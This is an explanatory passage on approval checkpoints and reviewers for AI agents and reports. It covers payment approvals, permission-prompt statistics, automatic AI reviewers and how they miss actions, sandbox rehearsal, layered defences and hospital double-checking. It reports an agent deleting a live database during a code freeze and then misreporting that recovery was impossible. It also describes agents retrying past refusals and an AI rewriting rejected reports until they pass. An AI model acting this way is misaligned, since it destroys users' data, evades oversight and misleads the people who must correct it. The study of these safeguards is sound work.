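2. **Test.** A program checks that the supplier is on the approved list, that the account number matches the company's register, that nobody has already paid this invoice, and that the week's payments to this supplier are within a set total.
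3. **Approve.** The amount is over $2,000, so the order goes to an employee, who sees the invoice beside it.
4. **Execute.** The payment system sends exactly the order that the employee approved. It does not ask the agent to write the order again.
5. **Record.** The system stores the order, the test results, the employee's name and the bank's confirmation.

If the connection drops before the bank confirms a $4,200 payment, the agent may conclude that the payment failed and try again, and the supplier could receive $8,400. Before any retry, the system should look up the order number at the bank to check whether the first payment went through.

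### When the details change after approval

Suppose the employee approves the payment at 10 a.m., and the system records only that she approved "invoice 1042". At 10:05 someone updates the supplier's account number after receiving a forged email. The system looks up the account when it sends the money, so it pays the fraudster through an account the employee never saw, even though she checked the order properly.

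*Mind the Gap* (2025) describes how AI agents read something in one step and act on it in a later one, assuming that nothing has changed in between. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that three countermeasures combined reduced the share of agent runs with such a fault from 12% to 8%. Two thirds of the faults remained, so a company shouldn't rely on the agent to notice the change.

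The payment system can prevent the substitution by attaching the approval to the exact account number, amount and recipient the employee saw. If any of these differs, the approval no longer counts and the order goes back to her. Each approval should also work only once.

Locking the values doesn't help if the order goes out of date. The supplier might cancel the invoice at noon, which would make the 10 a.m. order wrong even though nobody altered it. The system should therefore repeat the quick tests just before it pays, and approvals should expire after a few hours.

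Broad approvals are riskier still. OpenAI explains that users of Codex, its coding agent, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. Approving it for the session saves time, but it means the user is approving commands that the agent hasn't written yet.

### How often people approve

The best figures on approval come from coding agents, because they ask users for permission often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

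Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If 97% of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. A better measure of care is how often people refuse a dangerous command, which Anthropic tested with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it had no harmful effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the fading attention described earlier.

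Anthropic's automatic reviewer, an AI model that judges each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). People refused only 6 that it would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%, but people would have had to answer all those prompts.

Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own code, so some may have assumed that nothing there was worth protecting. Even with a large allowance for this, approval prompts would still look weak, because the catch rate was only 13.6%.

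People seem to object more often when an approval request is worth reading. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. They had read the plans, though many probably wanted a different design and saw no danger.

Prompts also encourage people to bypass them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

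*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action, another reviewed only those that an AI model referred to them, and a third wrote standing rules in advance.

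| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model, with referrals to the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The AI model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them, so the whole arrangement caught only 53.9%. The standing rules did worst because participants, who could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. That postponed the decision to a moment when the purchase looked useful.

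The money was imaginary, and some participants may have just wanted the lounge pass. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the group with standing rules, and the difference between that group and the AI-model group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, the study is a reason to decide some supplier payments in advance, for example by never letting the agent pay an account that isn't in the register.

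### What automatic reviewers catch

Both companies now offer an AI reviewer in place of most permission prompts. Claude Code's version is called auto mode, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. In OpenAI's version, a separate agent reviews any request to act outside the sandbox, a restricted area where Codex can work without asking permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer refused 7 of the other 720. Codex found a safer route in 4 of those cases and asked the user in the other 3, so it interrupted the user 3 times instead of 720.

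The published catch rates vary widely with the test. The lowest comes from an independent stress test of auto mode that used deliberately vague requests to clean up or restart things. The figures below are from a summary, BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

| Test | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real actions that exceeded the request | 83% | 0.4% |
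| Anthropic, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 94.3% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, the dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 89% | Not given |
| Trębacz and colleagues, artificial actions that exceeded the request | 90.3% | 0.9% |
| BestHub, 253 actions after vague requests | 19.0% | 19.8% |

Anthropic measured its 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff. OpenAI's 0.9% is the share of requests the reviewer refused although users had approved them. This figure is a rough false alarm rate, because users approve some requests they shouldn't.

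Anthropic calls its 17% miss rate on real actions "the honest number". The figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history.

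This also helps explain the result for vague requests, where consent is hardest to judge. Some of the missed actions never reached the AI reviewer, because auto mode allows file edits inside the project without review. Among the actions it did review, the miss rate was still 70.3%. The test used an earlier model, and Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode, so the current rate may be lower.

People disagree about consent too. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether an agent had permission for each of 106 changes in office tasks. For 28 of the changes, neither yes nor no got a majority. A catch rate for unauthorised actions therefore depends partly on who labelled them.

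False alarms matter less here than at the imaginary institute. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. At Anthropic's error rates for real actions, auto mode would stop about 8 of them along with 40 harmless ones, so only one stop in six would be correct. An editor might start ignoring a checkpoint that was wrong so often, but here the refusal goes to the agent, which usually tries another way. The agent may keep trying until something dangerous gets through, so Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

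Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the sessions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment suggests that these reviews will work only if they are rare and the reviewer has time for them.

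### Running the action in a copy first

A reviewer that reads only the command may be unable to tell what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", which runs whatever clean-up instructions a project contains. The same command removes temporary files in one project and deletes the source code and its history in another.

The Caper system runs an agent's command before deciding whether to keep its effects. It saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, cuts off the network and records what happens as the command runs. A short report lists the files that changed, any attempts to connect to the internet and any reading of passwords. An AI reviewer compares these effects with what the user asked for. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the changed workspace. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

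Running the command before review also closes the gap between approval and execution, because the command runs only once and the system keeps the result the reviewer saw.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. An AI reviewer that saw only the conversation and the command let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. When the reviewer also saw Caper's report of the command's effects, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm and 1.0% of the harmless versions were blocked. Replacing the reviewer inside Claude Code with Caper cut the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%.

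The researchers built this test themselves, around the kind of harm Caper can detect. On 682 more varied tasks, adding Caper to Claude Code reduced harm only from 14.8% to 10.0%. The researchers acknowledge that Caper could miss harm split across several innocent-looking commands, and neither test included an attacker who tried this. Caper also can't rehearse a bank transfer, because the money would really leave the account, so the method suits files and databases better than payments or emails.

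### The deleted database

In July 2025, an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had spent nine days building an app with the agent. SaaStr says it lost 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. But nothing in the system could enforce this instruction to the agent, so the freeze was closer to an advisory checklist than to a checkpoint.

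An approval prompt might have stopped the deletion. If the prompt had described the command as deleting his live database during a freeze, Lemkin would surely have refused it. But the app used a single database for both testing and live data, so the command might have looked like a routine deletion of test records. An automatic reviewer that read his instructions could have detected the freeze, but the tests of auto mode show that it might still have allowed the command.

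A fixed permission would have been more reliable. If the agent's database account had been unable to delete anything during the freeze, the command would have failed regardless of why the agent issued it. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent later "admitted" to panicking, but that explanation is also generated text and is weak evidence of the cause.

Replit separated the two databases. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to a development database, while the published app uses a different one. This separation would have kept the live records out of the agent's reach without asking Lemkin anything. A faulty app could still damage live data once published, so it would need a check before release.

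Lemkin recovered the data using Replit's database restore, which he nearly didn't try because he believed the agent when it said recovery was impossible. Anyone who relies on undoing an agent's actions should test the restore process before an accident and get instructions from the documentation, not from the agent that caused the damage.

### Checks at machine speed

Stock markets had to deal with fast automatic actions before AI agents existed. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls for mistaken orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq.

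Two years later, such controls proved inadequate at a broker called Knight Capital. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, the firm's automatic system was processing 212 small customer orders on 1 August 2012. In 45 minutes it sent millions of orders to the market and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In its announcement, reproduced in UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, the SEC blamed a known coding defect that left the system unable to recognise when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

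The system was making about 1,500 trades a second. If an employee had needed ten seconds to read a warning and press a stop button, the system would have made about 15,000 more trades in that time.

Knight had a tool that monitored its risk. Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, explains that the firm had not connected the tool to order entry, so orders continued after Knight passed its own capital limits. The system kept trading while staff looked for the fault. The firm lost $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. It later paid $12 million to settle the charges, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

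Each order might have looked normal by itself, so a useful test had to compare it with the others. A program could have compared the shares bought with the shares customers had ordered, or the firm's total position with its capital. Both tests need only arithmetic, which a computer can do for every order without a noticeable delay.

The same tests work for an AI agent. If the supplier-payment agent normally makes 100 payments a day, the system could halt it after 30 in an hour. If the agent got stuck in a loop and paid $300 every second, the company would lose $9,000 instead of more than $1 million in the first hour.

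Such rules don't test whether an action is wise or whether anyone wanted it. If a customer asks for 100 shares of one company and the system buys 100 shares of another with a similar name, the order is within every limit. The limits also have to be high enough for busy days, so a small, steady number of wrong payments may never reach them. The limits prevent disasters, but someone still has to check for ordinary mistakes.

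### Needing fewer approvals

Approval works better when people are asked for it less often. Several arrangements can reduce the number of requests by limiting the harm a wrong action can do.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent prepares a draft | Anything leaving before a person sends it | The person sends it unread |
| The agent works in a test copy | Damage to live files and records | A fault appears only in the live system |
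| A spending limit | Losses above the limit | Wrong payments below it |
| Delayed execution | Harm from mistakes that someone notices in time | Nobody looks during the delay |
| Undo | Lasting damage to files and records | Someone has already read, copied or spent what went out |

Drafts work well for emails and public posts, but they rely on someone reading them carefully, and more than a third of the doctors in the simulation sent each faulty reply unedited. A spending limit doesn't depend on anyone's attention. If the agent pays from an account that starts each day with only $40,000, no mistake can cost more than that in a day, even one that nobody thought to test for.

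Delaying an action is useful only if a person or program checks it during the delay. Holding payments until 4 p.m. lets a program compare the whole day's orders and find the three instalments of $1,400. If the system sends everything at 4 p.m. without checking, the company has paid its suppliers later for no benefit.

An agent can work without asking for permission if every change can be undone, which is why auto mode allows edits to project files. But someone has to notice the damage and decide to reverse it. In Wu and colleagues' tests, one system showed the agent its changes after each command and let it undo them. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 3 of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm.

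Restoring a database can also erase valid data. If the last snapshot is from midnight and the deletion happens at 3 p.m., restoring it loses 15 hours of orders. Replit's supplier Neon describes a safer method, which is to open the old version as a separate copy so people can look at it before deciding what to restore.

Restoring a snapshot can't undo a payment. The company can ask for its money back, but the recipient may refuse, as some of Revlon's creditors did. The company could let the agent pay small invoices to known suppliers from the limited account and hold the rest for approval. If that left ten of the 100 daily payments, an employee with an hour could spend six minutes on each, long enough to open the invoice and telephone a supplier whose account number has changed.

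## Guarding against the failure of the only check

The main objection to a single checkpoint is that it passes every error its tests can't detect. Suppose an institute's checkpoint has no test for mistaking a correlation for a cause. Every report with that mistake passes, year after year, and readers who trust the checkpoint may read less closely.

The usual answer is to add more checkers. This works very well if they miss different errors, but much less well otherwise.

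### Three readers and one checkpoint

Suppose three people read every report, any of them can stop it, and each catches 60% of the faulty ones. If their misses are independent, all three would miss 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the faulty reports. The institute would then publish two or three faulty reports a year, instead of the 8 that get past its current checkpoint, which catches 80%.

Now suppose that a quarter of the errors are invisible to all three readers, perhaps because they all rely on the same out-of-date database, and that each reader catches 80% of the rest. Each still catches 60% of all errors (0.75 × 0.8), but together they catch only

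0.75 × (1 − 0.2³) = 74.4%

That is worse than the checkpoint, and the institute would publish about 10 faulty reports a year. Nearly all of those would contain errors that such readers can't see, so even a hundred such readers could not catch more than 75%.

Testing the readers one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each scores 60% whether or not they share a blind spot. The institute has to give them all the same planted errors and count how many everyone missed. Out of 60 errors, about 4 would get past every reader if the readers were independent, compared with about 15 if they shared the blind spot.

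*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Multiplying the miss rates shows what a layer is worth only if the layers fail independently, and the available measurements suggest that they often don't. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes a test of seven defences against attempts to trick an AI model into breaking its rules. Failures were correlated in all 15 pairs that the researchers could measure, with coefficients from 0.30 to 0.75, where 0 means no relationship. For the three readers with a shared blind spot, the coefficient is 0.5. Most of the correlation disappeared among attacks of similar difficulty, so the defences may share no specific flaw, and some attacks may simply be hard for all of them to stop. Either way, an attack that gets past one defence is more likely to get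 past another.

People who work separately can also make the same mistakes. In one experiment, programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but in a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

More readers also raise more false alarms. If each of the three wrongly stops 5% of sound reports, and these mistakes are independent, together they stop about 14%, or 280 a year instead of the 98 that one reader would stop. Requiring two of the three to agree before stopping a report would bring the false alarm rate below 1%, but independent readers would then catch only 65% of faulty reports.

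Even the 93.6% may not be worth its price. The three readers, at $10 each, cost $20 more per report than the checkpoint, but the additional errors they catch save only about $13 per report at $5,000 an error.

### What happened when hospitals required a second nurse

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) found limited evidence on whether this reduces errors. A later review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2019), found ten observational studies and three randomised trials, two in hospitals and one in a simulation. It rated three of the 13 studies as good. One of these found fewer errors with double checking, one found no significant difference, and the third measured only how often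 nurses did the check. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

The largest trial in the review covered 129,234 doses on three wards of a geriatric unit. Staff recorded about 2.1 errors per 1,000 doses with double checking and 3.0 with single checking. Double checking looks promising on these figures, though the trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which probably missed many errors.

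In the simulation, nurses had to notice a wrong drug and a wrong dose. All the nurses who double-checked caught the wrong drug, compared with 54% of those who checked alone. Only 33% of those who double-checked caught the wrong dose, compared with 9% of those who checked alone. However, the two groups handled different medicines, and nurses may simply take more care with insulin.

Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second something that may influence her, such as "this is 5 milligrams, isn't it?", before she has worked out her own answer.

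In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital, where the rules required a double check for 3,563 of them. The nurses complied for 93.5% of those doses, but only 36 checks (1.0%) were independent, and the rest were primed.

The required checks made no significant difference to errors. The estimated odds of an error were 11% lower with the checks, but the true effect could plausibly range from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works. It does show that a hospital can comply closely with a double-checking rule while doing hardly any independent checks. Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

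The results were better when nurses had a choice. They double-checked about a quarter of the doses for which the rules didn't require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure and then taken the check seriously. More careful nurses may also have been more likely to double-check.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, ten on what affects whether nurses double-check and four on ways to improve compliance. Common obstacles were interruptions, heavy workloads and having no second nurse available. Junior nurses were also reluctant to challenge senior ones. At one hospital, nurses completed most steps of the check at least 90% of the time, but independently calculated the dose in fewer than a third of cases.

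*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes primed checking as "performative at best". The practice developed as a way to get the two signatures the hospital required. One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, replied to the 2019 review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. The institute argues that hospitals should still use independent double checks judiciously. This is reasonable because a lack of good studies doesn't prove that such checks fail. But an organisation that relies on a second reader should confirm that she opens the sources herself and records her verdict before seeing the first reader's.

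### Sagan's warning about redundancy

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his argument at length.

An extra component can cause all the others to fail. Sagan's example is an aircraft engine that catches fire and destroys the plane, which he assumes happens in 40% of engine failures. If each engine failed on 1% of flights, much more often than real ones do, a plane with one engine would crash on 1% of flights, one with two engines on 0.8%, and one with three on 1.2%. The third engine increases the risk of a destructive fire by more than it reduces the risk of losing all power. Similarly, an extra editor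 who can change the text might introduce an error after the other checks.

Unlike engines, guards also know about each other, so each may make less effort, believing that someone else will notice an intruder. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design expert Don Norman gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the fault, but one crash isn't enough evidence to confirm that.

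Sagan's third concern is that people take more risks when they have a backup. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers worried that cold weather would stop a rubber seal from working. Four senior managers at the company that made the booster rockets first supported a delay, then changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal. The cold affected both seals. The official inquiry explained the decision differently, emphasising pressure to launch, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed a culture that had gradually come to accept risky operations as normal.

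Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that these effects are possible but points out that nobody knows how strong they are. In Sagan's model of reduced effort, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead tried lowering it by 15% or 5% of its current value with each added guard. The table shows how effective the whole force would be.

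| Guards | Minus 15 points per extra guard | Minus 15% per extra guard | Minus 5% per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in all three models, but they give different results for a sixth. Bunn recommends using mock attacks to find out which model is closest to reality. A simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three concerns, but its results also depend on its assumptions.

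Experiments with pairs of inspectors give some support to both sides. In Cymek's (2024) *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, people searched images resembling mammograms for a rare letter "E". In one experiment, the second inspector could see the marks that the first had supposedly made. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, and first inspectors spent 8.9. Yet in the final part of the experiment, when the marks stopped appearing, pairs found an average of 6.1 of the 9 targets, while people working alone found 3.2. Pairs also raised more false alarms over the whole experiment (4.3 against 1.6).

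Missing a letter is probably a lapse of attention, and two people's lapses seldom coincide. Two editors who believe the same false claim would gain much less from working as a pair. Cymek also cites a document-checking experiment in which the second checker spent less time and missed more errors when the first was highly reliable.

The case for layering safeguards is strongest when one failure would be disastrous and no single safeguard is good enough. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of five safety techniques that each fail 1% of the time. If their failures were independent, all five would fail together once in ten billion times. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests using several independent, overlapping layers, but warns that they are unlikely to be sufficient on their own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains how AI can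 undermine this independence. If similar models write, defend and test the same software, a flaw of a kind they all tend to miss can pass every stage.

### When a second check is worth paying for

A second check should be judged by the share of the first check's misses that it catches. Its overall catch rate can be misleading, because most of the errors it catches may be ones the first check would have stopped.

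Of the institute's 500 complicated comparisons a year, about 37 are faulty, and the checkpoint misses about 7 of these. If a second check costs $16 per report, including delay and false alarms, checking the comparisons that pass would cost about $7,200 a year. Each error caught would save $4,950, so the second check would have to catch about a fifth of the missed errors to pay for itself.

A second editor who works from the same sources in the same way might not manage that, even if she catches 80% of planted errors. A specialist who goes back to the original data might catch half, which would save about $11,000 a year after costs. For the 1,500 routine summaries, the same check would cost nearly $23,000 a year, and there would be less than one missed error to find on average.

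The institute could also spend the money on improving the first check or the AI drafts. Raising the checkpoint's catch rate from 80% to 90% would prevent four published errors a year and save $19,800. Halving the error rate of the drafts would also prevent four, and would avoid 16 repairs, saving $20,800. The savings are so similar that the choice depends mostly on which improvement costs less.

The errors found in audits can help with that choice. If most of the missed errors are mislabelled charts, adding a test to the existing checkpoint probably takes the least work. If the AI system keeps misreading one kind of table, giving it the data in another format makes more sense. A second check is easier to justify when the missed errors are varied and harmful, and only someone with different knowledge would notice them.

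Hospitals have had some success preventing errors earlier. *Tackling medication errors* reports that electronic prescribing with built-in advice significantly reduces medication errors, but that the value of double checking remains uncertain. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites two Australian studies in which electronic medication systems modestly but significantly reduced errors when nurses gave medicines.

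### How a working checkpoint gets worse

A checkpoint can become less useful even if nobody changes its tests, because authors, managers and AI models change around it.

| What goes wrong | Sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Authors stop checking their drafts | More obvious faults reach the checkpoint | Authors stay responsible for accuracy and repairs |
| Authors write to satisfy the tests | Fewer stops, but just as many errors in audits | Some tests vary from report to report |
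| Managers override stops | Overrides increase before deadlines | The institute logs overrides and reviews them later |
| Exceptions become routine | People keep giving the same reason | Every exception has an end date |
| The AI model changes | More planted errors get through | Retests after each change and regular audits of passed reports |

If authors stopped checking and the error rate rose from 2% to 10%, the institute would publish 40 faulty reports a year, as many as it would with careful authors and no checkpoint. It can watch for this by estimating the number of faulty drafts, which is the number of real catches divided by the catch rate. Normally that is 32 divided by 0.8, or 40 a year. If the checkpoint caught 64, there would probably be about 80 faulty drafts.

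Keeping an author's name on the report is not enough. Rochia (2026), a former compliance officer, warns in the opinion piece *Don't Trust. Verify* that a named person's approval can satisfy an auditor even if nobody can explain how the AI system reached its answer. The institute could require authors to show the source of each main figure before submitting a report.

An author can satisfy a test without fixing the problem, as the Delaware lawyers did when they removed quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. An AI system can do this quickly by rewriting a rejected report until it passes. If each superficial rewrite has an independent 20% chance of passing, a faulty report has a 67% chance of passing within five rewrites.

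Varying the tests, for example by tracing a different random set of claims in each report, makes them harder to prepare for. But a resubmitted report might then skip the test it failed. The check should repeat that test along with any new ones, and a person should examine the report if it fails again.

Overrides are harder to judge because the manager is often right. About three quarters of the stopped reports are sound, so banning overrides would delay good reports and encourage people to bypass the checkpoint. Norman warns that dedicated workers will defeat any safeguard that keeps them from doing their jobs, for example by propping open a locked door.

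The institute should therefore allow overrides but record who made each one, why, and what evidence they looked at. An expert can then examine the reports released this way. About 5 in every 20 will be faulty if managers override stops without judging them, and far fewer if they judge well.

Exceptions often seem harmless at first. Suppose the institute skips the check for 20 reports during a busy week. If 2% of reports contain errors, there is a 67% chance that all 20 are sound, so a week without trouble is little evidence that the check was unnecessary. Staff may still take it as proof and ask for the same exception again. Giving each exception an end date forces someone to decide whether to renew it. If people keep needing the same exception, the institute should audit a sample of the unchecked reports and then either change the rule or enforce it.

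A change of AI model can be hard to notice in the log. The checkpoint normally stops about 11 reports a month, of which about 3 are faulty. If a new model made errors that were harder to detect and the catch rate fell to 40%, the checkpoint would still stop between 9 and 10 reports a month, well within ordinary monthly variation. Managers might take the drop as a sign that the new model was better.

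### Correcting errors after release

The institute will still publish some faulty reports, so it needs a way to correct or withdraw them. Suppose a faulty report does $5,000 of harm, spread evenly over 100 days. A correction on day 40 that reaches every reader prevents $3,000 of that harm. If the institute did this for 4 of its 8 faulty reports each year, it would prevent $12,000 of harm a year, slightly more than it would save by hiring the specialist.

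Corrections reach only some readers, so the institute should send them by every route the original took. Newsletter subscribers need another email, and partners who copied the data feed need a replacement file. The web page should state what changed and when, because someone who used the old figure can't tell from a silent edit that it was wrong. If the main conclusion no longer holds, withdrawing the report is clearer than rewriting it. The institute should also correct any other reports that relied on it.

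Readers need an address for reporting errors, and someone at the institute has to be responsible for replying. Each confirmed error should go into the next planted-error test.

Correction works much less well for an AI agent's payments than for reports, because the recipient may keep the money. A company that uses AI for both should therefore consider a second, different check for large payments before it adds one for reports.
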